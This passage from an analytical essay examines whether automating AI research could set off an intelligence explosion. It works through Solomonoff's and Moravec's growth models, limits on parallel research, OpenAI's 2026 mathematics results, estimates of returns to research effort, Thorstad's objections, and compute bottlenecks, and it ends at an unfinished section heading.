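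Yampolskiy makes a similar point about IQ tests. Most have a time limit, so thinking faster raises the score, and an average person who thought 1,000 times as fast would score above 100. Hall's question is therefore about which problems an average person would fail to solve even with unlimited time. Someone who runs out of time on a test might answer the remaining questions correctly the next day, but someone who has stared at one question for an hour without seeing the pattern might not see it in a thousand hours. Research contains both kinds of problem, and nobody knows in what proportion. A fast mind of modest ability is suited to searches like AlphaEvolve's, which test thousands of changes, but may not be suited to inventing a new kind of AI system.

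### A speed explosion from inside and outside

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. He imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software and asks what they and the people outside would notice as their computers improved.

If engineers sped up the whole virtual world, minds and surroundings alike, its inhabitants would notice only if they could see the real world, where everything would seem to slow down. Hutter remarks that people outside would look slower to them, but not dumber. Those outside would see the virtual world speed up until they could follow it only by recording events and replaying them in slow motion, and they would fall further and further behind. But the inhabitants would have only the thoughts they would have had anyway.

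If only the minds speed up, they can think for longer about everything they observe, which should lead to better decisions, but they get less new information for each hour of thought. Speeding up only the surroundings does the reverse. A person whose colleagues answered every question instantly would be better informed but would have less time to think between answers. Hutter expects the gains from either change to run out at some point. For example, a researcher who thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would experience a one-day experiment as lasting almost three years, and would probably run out of useful thoughts about it long before the result arrived.

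The value of speed depends on the problem. Hutter points out that noughts and crosses has an easily learned best strategy, and a player who knows it can't play better by thinking faster. Chess has a best strategy too, but finding it would take more computation than is feasible in our universe, so a chess program keeps getting stronger as its computer gets faster. Many AI programs are like this. Researchers call them anytime algorithms because they can give an answer at any time and usually give a better one if they run for longer. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence. Speeding up a mind makes it more capable if it has a method that uses the extra time. A dog has no such method for chess, so thinking faster would not help it play.

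### Solomonoff's model

The best-known argument that speed alone could cause an intelligence explosion is Solomonoff's. In its simple version, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, which means that all of them fit into four years.

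| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | just under 4 years | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 4 years | about 1 million times |

To the AI researchers, this process is unremarkable and never ends, because each doubling takes two years by their own clock. Hutter describes the same effect in his virtual world, where the inhabitants' endless future can fit into a finite time outside.

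The model depends on several assumptions:

- Every doubling takes the same amount of thought, however many doublings came before it.
- Thought is the only thing that takes time, so nobody has to wait for an experiment or a factory.
- The researchers move to each new generation of chips as soon as they have designed it.
- Chips have no physical limit.

In this model, the twentieth doubling takes two minutes, and in that time a new chip has to be designed and manufactured and every researcher moved onto it. The assumptions must fail well before that, but the model could still be roughly right for a while, and that would matter a great deal because ten doublings would be a thousandfold increase in speed.

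This version is a simplification of Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, where people keep working alongside the machines and somebody has to pay for the computers. At the time, computing power per dollar doubled about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so that it would double once there were as many artificial ones as human ones. He let c stand for the size of the whole community, with the human part counted as 1, and x for the amount of computing power a dollar buys. R is the amount spent each year on new artificial scientists. The model then has two equations:

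dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation means that the community grows faster when people spend more or when a dollar buys more. The second means that the percentage growth of x is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, which makes x double every four years if people do all the work. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term causes the explosion. Once the community is large, doubling its size makes it grow about four times as fast, and a quantity that grows like this reaches infinity at a finite date. A smaller budget delays that date, but less than proportionally. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much computing power as the whole human community has. With that budget, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of it, this takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21.

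Solomonoff thought the middle case realistic. He suggested that the scientific community might grow a hundredfold in those 11 years, but he did not expect anything to become infinite. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which so far had required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He admitted that he was relying on faith in past performance for technologies nobody had yet discovered.

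Some economists reject on principle any model, like Solomonoff's, in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, since that cannot happen. Sandberg (2009), who cites two such papers in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, considers this too strict, because a model can describe growth well for years and go wrong only as it approaches the infinity. That seems right, and it also means that the infinity in Solomonoff's model is no evidence for or against an explosion. The model's relevance depends on how long its assumptions hold.

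### How large the speed-up has to be

The model can explode even if computers do not double in speed with each generation. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec looked for the smallest speed-up that would be enough. He first supposed that computers do all the research and that every new piece of knowledge multiplies their speed. For example, a better algorithm might halve the work, a better computer design might double the computation from the same number of components, and a better circuit might double the number of components that fit on a chip. Together, these would make the computer eight times as fast. He then called the assumption that gains multiply too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker assumptions.

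If the speed of computers rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially and never reaches infinity, but if speed rises as the square of knowledge, knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec notes that the power of each computer and the number of computers might both rise in proportion to knowledge, in which case their total power would rise as the square.

Ord restates the finding in terms of generations of machines. Suppose each generation takes the same amount of thought to design and the first takes two years. If the generations think 1, 2, 3 and 4 times as fast as the first, and so on, they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. The first ten then take about six years and the first hundred about ten, and the total grows without limit. If they instead think 1, 4, 9 and 16 times as fast, and so on, the total always stays below three years and four months.

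*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that any power above 1 is enough for knowledge to become infinite in a finite time, though this happens later as the power gets closer to 1. Moravec had expected the dividing line to be much further from simple proportion. The table applies his equations to an imaginary stock of knowledge that starts at 1. One unit of time is how long knowledge takes to grow about 2.7-fold in the first row.

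| Research speed rises in proportion to | After 1 unit | After 3 units | After 9 units | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2.7 | 20 | about 8,100 | never |
| Knowledge to the power of 1.1 | 2.9 | 35 | 10 billion | after 10 units |
| Knowledge × (1 + its logarithm) | 5.6 | about 194 million | a number with over 3,500 digits | never |
| Knowledge squared | infinite | | | after 1 unit |

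After nine units, the second row is about to reach infinity, but the third row is vastly further ahead even though it never reaches infinity. So whether a model reaches infinity is a poor guide to how much happens in the period people care about. In both notes, thought is also the only input, and knowledge turns into faster computers without delay.

### One fast mind or many copies

A developer can use more computing power to run an AI faster, where the hardware allows it, or to run more copies. For the same total amount of thinking, extra speed is more useful than extra copies. A mind that is 1,000 times as fast as a person could do the work of 1,000 people by taking each person's part in turn, if it had enough memory. But 1,000 people can't always match the fast mind, because some work has to be done in sequence. If a proof has 100 steps, and each takes a person a day of thought and depends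 on the one before, the fast mind could finish in about two and a half hours, while 1,000 people would still need 100 days.

Solomonoff's other reason for preferring one large mind was that its parts could share ideas far more fully than scientists can by talking. He therefore expected a machine n times as large to have much more than n times the scientific output. In an afterthought to his paper, he said he had probably overestimated, by a factor of at least three to ten, how large a machine would have to be to match all the world's computer scientists.

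However, it is easier to add copies of an AI than to make one think faster. Walsh observes that computer speeds may have levelled off, and that computers now process more data by doing more things at once. Solomonoff noted that teaching the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but that teaching the next would cost very little, because engineers could copy the first machine's memory. This also answers part of Walsh's point about experience, since only one copy needs the years of training. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if minds can be copied.

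Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They add that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make this workforce 100 times as large within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Suppose a company replaces its 2,000 human researchers with 20 million artificial ones of equal ability. Its workforce has then doubled a little over 13 times. If each doubling makes progress 40% faster, the company ends up about 90 times as fast as before. If each doubling adds only 10%, it ends up about three and a half times as fast. The size of the workforce is therefore less important than how much each doubling speeds up progress, and Hutter was not optimistic about that. He saw no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent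 the decision is.

### How many researchers can usefully work at once

The calculation above assumes that the thirteenth doubling is worth as much as the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A manufacturer with twice as many workers, machines and materials can always build a second factory and make twice as many goods. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because a discovery only needs to be made once. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

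Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of trying to raise productivity at a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in the next ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". Another example is software from Anthropic that coordinates teams of AI agents. He argues that the tools available at any moment limit how many researchers can contribute.

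If the limit were 100,000, for instance, 20 million AI researchers would achieve no more than 100,000 would. If better tools then raised it by 20% a year, the effective research effort would grow by 20% a year, even if the number of copies doubled every month. Whether an explosion follows depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual models are right.
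- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to keep up exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Researchers cannot try every possible AI system at once, so they have to choose which ones to try, and they choose better if they have seen earlier results. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with ten trillion adjustable numbers, each either 0 or 1, would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

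AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects the limit to make one large jump when machines take over from people. But copies tend to share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects this to change, since developers can alter an artificial network far more than anyone can alter a brain, and AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones.

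Trammell makes a convincing case that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once, but nobody knows where it is. If it is a billion, it hardly matters for the next few years, but if it is 10,000, most of the workforce that Chan and colleagues describe would be idle. He proposes to measure it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His argument applies more to adding copies than to speeding them up, because a faster mind finishes a sequence of thoughts sooner, though it still has to wait for experiments.

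### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics comes closest to testing what thinking alone can do, since it needs no laboratory and a finished proof is usually much easier to check than to find. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem and finished within 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person with a full-time job.

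So many agents can solve one hard problem in a few days, even though the steps of a proof depend on one another. We can't tell from this result how many of the 10,000 agents were useful, or how long 1,000 would have taken. We also can't separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of their quality, and a million copies of a weaker model might have found nothing. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars and used an internal model that it called "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra.

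The agents also had earlier human work to build on. Scientific American explains that two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had seen a way to break the equations with a term for an outside force, which most experts leave out. About a year before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up this approach with the help of Anthropic's language models. In August they proved that a simpler set of equations, which describes fluids without friction, can blow up. OpenAI's proof of the full problem used a similar method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted it after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and, according to Scientific American, said the company's model had independently solved the simpler equations by totally different means.

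Whoever is right, the 88 hours do not include the years that people spent developing the approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. The proof is therefore better evidence that AI can pursue a promising approach extremely fast than that it can find one without help. Bubeck's account of the simpler equations suggests, however, that AI can also find approaches without help to some extent.

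A month later OpenAI took a broader approach, posting 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them with very little human guidance. Trammell's limit hardly applies to work like this, because work on one problem doesn't have to wait for the answer to another. A developer with twice as many copies of the model can attempt twice as many problems.

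The other 91% are harder to interpret. A longer attempt or thousands of agents might solve some of them, as happened with the Navier–Stokes problem. Others might need an idea that this model would never have, just as Hall's person of average IQ cannot see the pattern. Running the same model on them for 1,000 times as long would test fairly directly how much speed helps.

These results are strong evidence against the view that more thinking makes little difference to discovery. But they come from a field where a failed attempt uses only computing power and checking can reveal a mistake quickly. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts after one day because of a sign error. In medicine, it can take years of trials to find out that an idea about a drug is wrong, and faster thinking does not shorten the trials. AI research lies in between, because programmers can test some changes in minutes,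 while others need a long training run.

The agents also did not have to decide what was worth proving. The Clay Mathematics Institute had posed the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000 and offered a million dollars for a solution. A researcher trying to build a better AI often starts without a stated problem, and may spend more time working out the question than answering it. It is unclear how much 10,000 agents would speed up that part of the work.

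## Whether gains in ability outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas

An AI that improves itself becomes more capable with each improvement, but the remaining improvements tend to be harder to find. Progress speeds up if ability rises faster than difficulty, and slows down if difficulty rises faster. Economists have measured how quickly ideas get harder to find in several industries, and researchers have recently tried to do the same for AI.

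### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

For nearly fifty years, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated how much research this took. They divided the total research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers by the wage of a highly educated worker to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for. That number was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971, although chips were improving no faster, so each researcher was contributing one eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The fall is still eightfold if they count only the share of each company's research that relates to semiconductors, estimated from its patents.

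The same thing happened in farming, medicine and the United States economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, American research effort has grown 23-fold, while productivity growth has slowed a little.

The effort behind chips rose 18-fold, but the chips themselves became millions of times denser, so these figures may count less heavily against an intelligence explosion than they seem to. Bloom and colleagues account for improvement by calculating β (beta), the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% of improvement. Chip density grew at 35% a year, compounded continuously, and research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β for chips is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is 3.4, and for corn yields it is between 4.5 and 7.2. The chip industry used up its easy ideas quickly because it was improving quickly, and chips, the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find,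 have one of the lowest values of β in the study.

### The growth equation

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. If today's software counts as 1, software that gives the same performance with half the computing power counts as 2.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the effective amount of research labour, human or artificial.
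- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as it does for chips. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish in shallow water that bite at anything go first, and the ones left are deeper and warier.

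Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, the numerator is constant while the denominator grows as software improves, so growth slows for any β above zero. Keeping growth steady requires continually adding researchers, as the chip industry did.

Under full automation, the software supplies the researchers. If a company has a fixed stock of computers and its AI systems become twice as efficient to run, it can run twice as many of them. Effective labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on how many computers the company has. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

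growth rate = (kA)^λ / A^β = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Economists usually compare these effects using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is 1, software improves by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, but progress doesn't stop. The earlier comparison of work and workforce followed the same rule, with λ equal to 1.

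(Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, but they are otherwise different numbers. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, for instance, his r is 1.8 and λ/β is 5. Here r always means λ/β.)

If λ is 1, the figures from Bloom and colleagues give an r of 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole economy. So r can be above or below 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. The figure for chips is probably too high for this purpose, because it counts spending on laboratory equipment as well as on people. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if labour grows but equipment does not.

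### Estimates for AI software

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards). They measured research input by counting the papers published in each field every year, and output by using existing estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given result had fallen. They then used Bayesian statistics, which start with a broad range of possible values and narrow it using the data.

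The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so the best guess for all three fields is that full automation would make progress accelerate. But the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The interval for computer vision goes down to 0.73, and the one for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which means progress there could either slow down quickly or accelerate sharply.

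Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. For example, the residual connections in today's language models owe a lot to work on computer vision, which a count of papers about language leaves out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different method, using data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. When software and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the software divided by that of the input. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, while OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold and its spending on computing power 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two thirds of the weight in research input, which makes r about 0.96. If staff were the only input, r would be about 1.3. An explosion requires r to be above 1, so whether these figures suggest that AI could set one off depends on what counts as research input.

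Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a newer central estimate of 1.07, based mainly on how fast the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen. This measure is closer to the quantity in the equation, because the computing power needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a company can run. He also collected earlier estimates, including one for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden and one for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues.

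| Estimate | What it covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is mild evidence for acceleration. The five estimates are not independent, though, because several use similar methods and all rely on a short and unusual period of history.

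### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly software would improve with such values under full automation. They average the central estimates from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency.

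| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Software quality | Pace of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8 times | 2.2 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 27 days | 16 months | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 16 days | 17 months | 512 times | 11 times |

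After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

Most of those 17 months would not feel like an explosion, because the shortest doublings come at the end. At today's pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, so the first 17 months bring a little over three years of progress. If the doublings kept shortening in the same way, infinitely many would fit into 19 months, so the equation must stop describing reality soon after the table ends, if not before.

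The example begins at today's pace, but a company that had just automated its research might have far more researchers than the day before, so the acceleration could start sooner. It would last only while r stayed above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because software efficiency has physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. If r fell below 1 after the fifth doubling, the pace would peak at just under four times today's.

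The result also changes a lot if r is slightly lower. If λ is 1 and β is 1.25, r is 0.8, which is well inside most of the ranges above. The same nine doublings would then take about seven and a half years, and by the end software would be improving at about a fifth of its original rate.

### A λ that is too large

A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers in a field would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as though each new researcher made the others more productive. In the standard theory, λ can't be above 1. Bloom and colleagues mention that the economist Michael Kremer considered the possibility of a higher λ, since a larger network of researchers can share more ideas, but duplicated work is the more obvious problem in a field where thousands of people pursue the same results.

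Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to the data. For each field they had only an average rate of progress, not a record of how quality changed from year to year. From an average rate they could estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, but could learn very little about either parameter alone. A λ of 2 with a β of 1.44 would fit about as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 0.72, because r is 1.39 in both cases. They hope the ratio is still fairly reliable even though the separate estimates are not.

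That may be so, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If we keep r at 1.39 and lower λ to 1, the pace takes about 23 months to rise tenfold. λ could well be lower still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that a hundred times as much research effort in one year would speed research up only about thirtyfold, which implies a λ of about 0.74. With that λ, the pace takes about 31 months to rise tenfold.

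Two and a half years is still soon. The more serious difficulty is that a lower λ requires r to stay above 1 through much more software improvement. Before the pace is ten times as fast, software has to become about 370 times as good if λ is 1.40, but more than 65,000 times as good if λ is 0.74, so progress is more likely to hit a limit first.

λ may also be higher for AI researchers than for human ones. A growing field usually hires its most talented people first, so later hires contribute less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this wouldn't happen with copies of an AI, since the millionth copy is as able as the first. The copies could still duplicate each other's work.

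### Why r may be lower or higher than the estimates

The most important reason for thinking that the estimates are too high is that computing power grew enormously during the years they cover. Some improvements in software only pay off at large scale. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains when developers have a lot of computing power for training and fairly small ones when they have little. Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, suggests that each increase in hardware opened up a fresh set of easy discoveries, because nobody had yet tried to design algorithms for computers of that size. If an AI company had to make do with the computers it already owned, that supply would dry up. Part of what looks like the fruit of research in the historical data would then really be the fruit of bigger machines, and r would be lower without them. (Experiments also need computing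 power, which is a separate limit.)

Other omissions push the estimates down. Most of the estimates cover only pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. They leave out the gains from further training and better tools, which have been large in recent years. Ho and Whitfill add that academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside AI companies. Including it would attribute the same progress to a smaller increase in effort, which would raise r.

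The assumption that E = kA may also be wrong. It holds exactly if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, since a company can then run proportionally more of them. But most estimates of r use the efficiency of training. More efficient training gives a company a better model, not more copies of the old one, so someone has to judge how many copies of the old model one copy of the better model is worth as a researcher. If better researchers can do things that no number of worse ones could, the equation gives too little weight to gains in ability, and the true r is higher. But Ho and Whitfill think intelligence itself may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would make r lower.

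Tadepalli tries to get round this by separating the two kinds of progress. He objects that the usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, "capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, research is eventually limited by how fast people can finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks without providing any more labour.

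His central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, so the low figure for efficiency matters most. When he drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, an explosion followed in 49% of 200,000 draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges come from noisy data about the past. The draws are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on growth in efficiency. An explosion followed in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

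All of this evidence comes from fields where research effort grew gradually, and the equation was originally designed for whole economies, which grow by a few per cent a year. A thousandfold increase in the research workforce within a year or two is far outside that range. So I put more weight on the finding that r is somewhere near 1 than on any more precise estimate.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

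Thorstad argues that the growth needed for an intelligence explosion is implausible. He is attacking the strong hypothesis that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Many researchers share some of his doubt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher considered explosive growth within two years of human-level AI unlikely but possible, giving it a 20% chance.

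Much of Thorstad's case rests on ideas getting harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. He doesn't think AIs doing research would escape this problem. They might be better than people at keeping up with a growing body of knowledge, but the easy discoveries would still run out, no matter who was making them. He adds that even a mild decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

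Thorstad is right that β is above zero for machines too, but the research workforce also compounds, and the condition on r compares its growth with the rise in difficulty. By his own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. With a β of 0.2, that would make further progress about 32 times as hard. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to the chips, there would have been 33 million times as much labour. With the β of 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy, difficulty would have grown far faster than the workforce. Thorstad's argument works only if β is larger than λ for AI software, and data on drugs and crops can't show whether it is.

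The same applies to Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI would become easier to improve as it became more intelligent. Bostrom cited Moore's Law as support, assuming that roughly constant effort had kept the number of transistors on a chip doubling. Thorstad replies that the effort had risen 18-fold. In the growth equation, Bostrom's assumption amounts to setting β at zero. Correcting it raises β to 0.2, which slows the explosion but leaves r at 5.

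Thorstad's best argument is that intelligence lags far behind the quantities that have grown so fast. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also doubts that anyone would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972. The choice of scale affects this comparison, since chess ratings are already logarithmic. But the argument challenges the assumption that the effective workforce is proportional to software quality (E = kA). If the workforce rises only as the square root of software quality, the growth rate depends on A^(λ/2 − β), and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. None of the central estimates in the table above is that high. If the workforce rises only as the logarithm of software quality, growth eventually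 slows for any β above zero.

Better software can make AI systems more efficient to run as well as more intelligent, and doubling their efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against an explosion that comes entirely from greater intelligence, but much weaker against one that comes from a growing number of AI systems that are already good enough at research.

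His remaining objections concern physical limits and bottlenecks, the steps that cannot go faster and so hold up the rest. Physical limits mean that r will eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues agree. Both objections are good reasons to doubt that growth would continue until machines surpassed us as far as we surpass mice, but they do not rule out a smaller and shorter speed-up, which would be enough for an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

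### The slowdown hypothesis and human evolution

In *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (2012), the cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti accept that human-like AI is possible but doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow. They argue that the recent history of AI and neuroscience points towards slower progress.

AI has advanced much faster since 2012 than this trend would suggest. Even if the trend had continued, we could not have inferred from it whether r is above 1. When people do the research and their number grows slowly, the equation predicts a slowdown for any β above zero, including the low values at which full automation would cause an explosion. To learn anything about r from a slowdown, we would also need to know how fast the research effort was growing.

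Yudkowsky replies that if better minds were exponentially harder to produce, each step in human evolution should have taken far longer than the one before. But the steps from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to modern humans each took very roughly two million years.

We can apply the equation to brain evolution by treating natural selection as a research effort that stayed about constant. Brain volume rose from around 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* to 900 in *Homo erectus* and 1,350 in modern humans. Equal gains in equal times imply a β of 1, which puts r at the threshold if λ is also 1. Yudkowsky would say that volume is the wrong measure. *Homo erectus* made stone axes and modern humans have been to the Moon, so the second step seems to have added much more ability than the first. In that case β is below 1 and, with λ still at 1, r is above 1.

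The reply is a good argument against the idea that every gain in intelligence must be much harder than the last, but it is less useful for estimating r for AI. Engineers look for the easiest improvements and make those first, while natural selection has no such foresight, so the two processes may run out of easy improvements at very different rates. The evolutionary record also covers fewer than two doublings, because brain volume only tripled between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, while the 17-month example requires nine.

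## Whether experiments, computing power and waiting time set the pace

The simplest form of the growth equation has one input, research labour. But a researcher has to try a new way of training a model to find out whether it works, and that takes computing power and time as well as labour.

Suppose one round of improvement takes ten days, eight for thinking and programming and two for waiting for a test run to finish. If AI systems do the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the round takes 2.8 days, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If they do it a hundred times as fast, the round takes just under 2.1 days and research goes 4.8 times as fast. Even if this work took no time, the two days of waiting would remain, so research can never go more than five times as fast. The limit would be the same if AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest.

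With a fivefold speed-up, a year's progress would take about ten weeks, but this gain would come only once. An AI already thinking a hundred times as fast as people would gain almost nothing from thinking faster still, so improving itself would no longer speed up the next improvement.

The calculation assumes that the two days are fixed. Researchers with plenty of time to think might design a shorter test, or skip a test whose result they could predict. The limit therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

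### Computing power as a second input

AI companies use computing power, or compute, to train the models they release, to run experiments, and to run AI systems that help with research. Experiments take a large share. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs and the other 90% into training that did not directly produce a released model.

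Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. A farmer, for example, can control weeds with more workers or with more weedkiller. Two inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other. A taxi firm with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures where a pair of inputs lies between these extremes. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. The table shows how research output changes when labour grows and compute stays the same, using the standard formula with a weight of one fifth on compute.

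| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40 | 251 | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 7.5 | 67 | 650 | none |

The second row matches the ten-day loop. There is a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, however much labour the company adds, and no ceiling if σ is 1 or more.

### The same data with opposite answers

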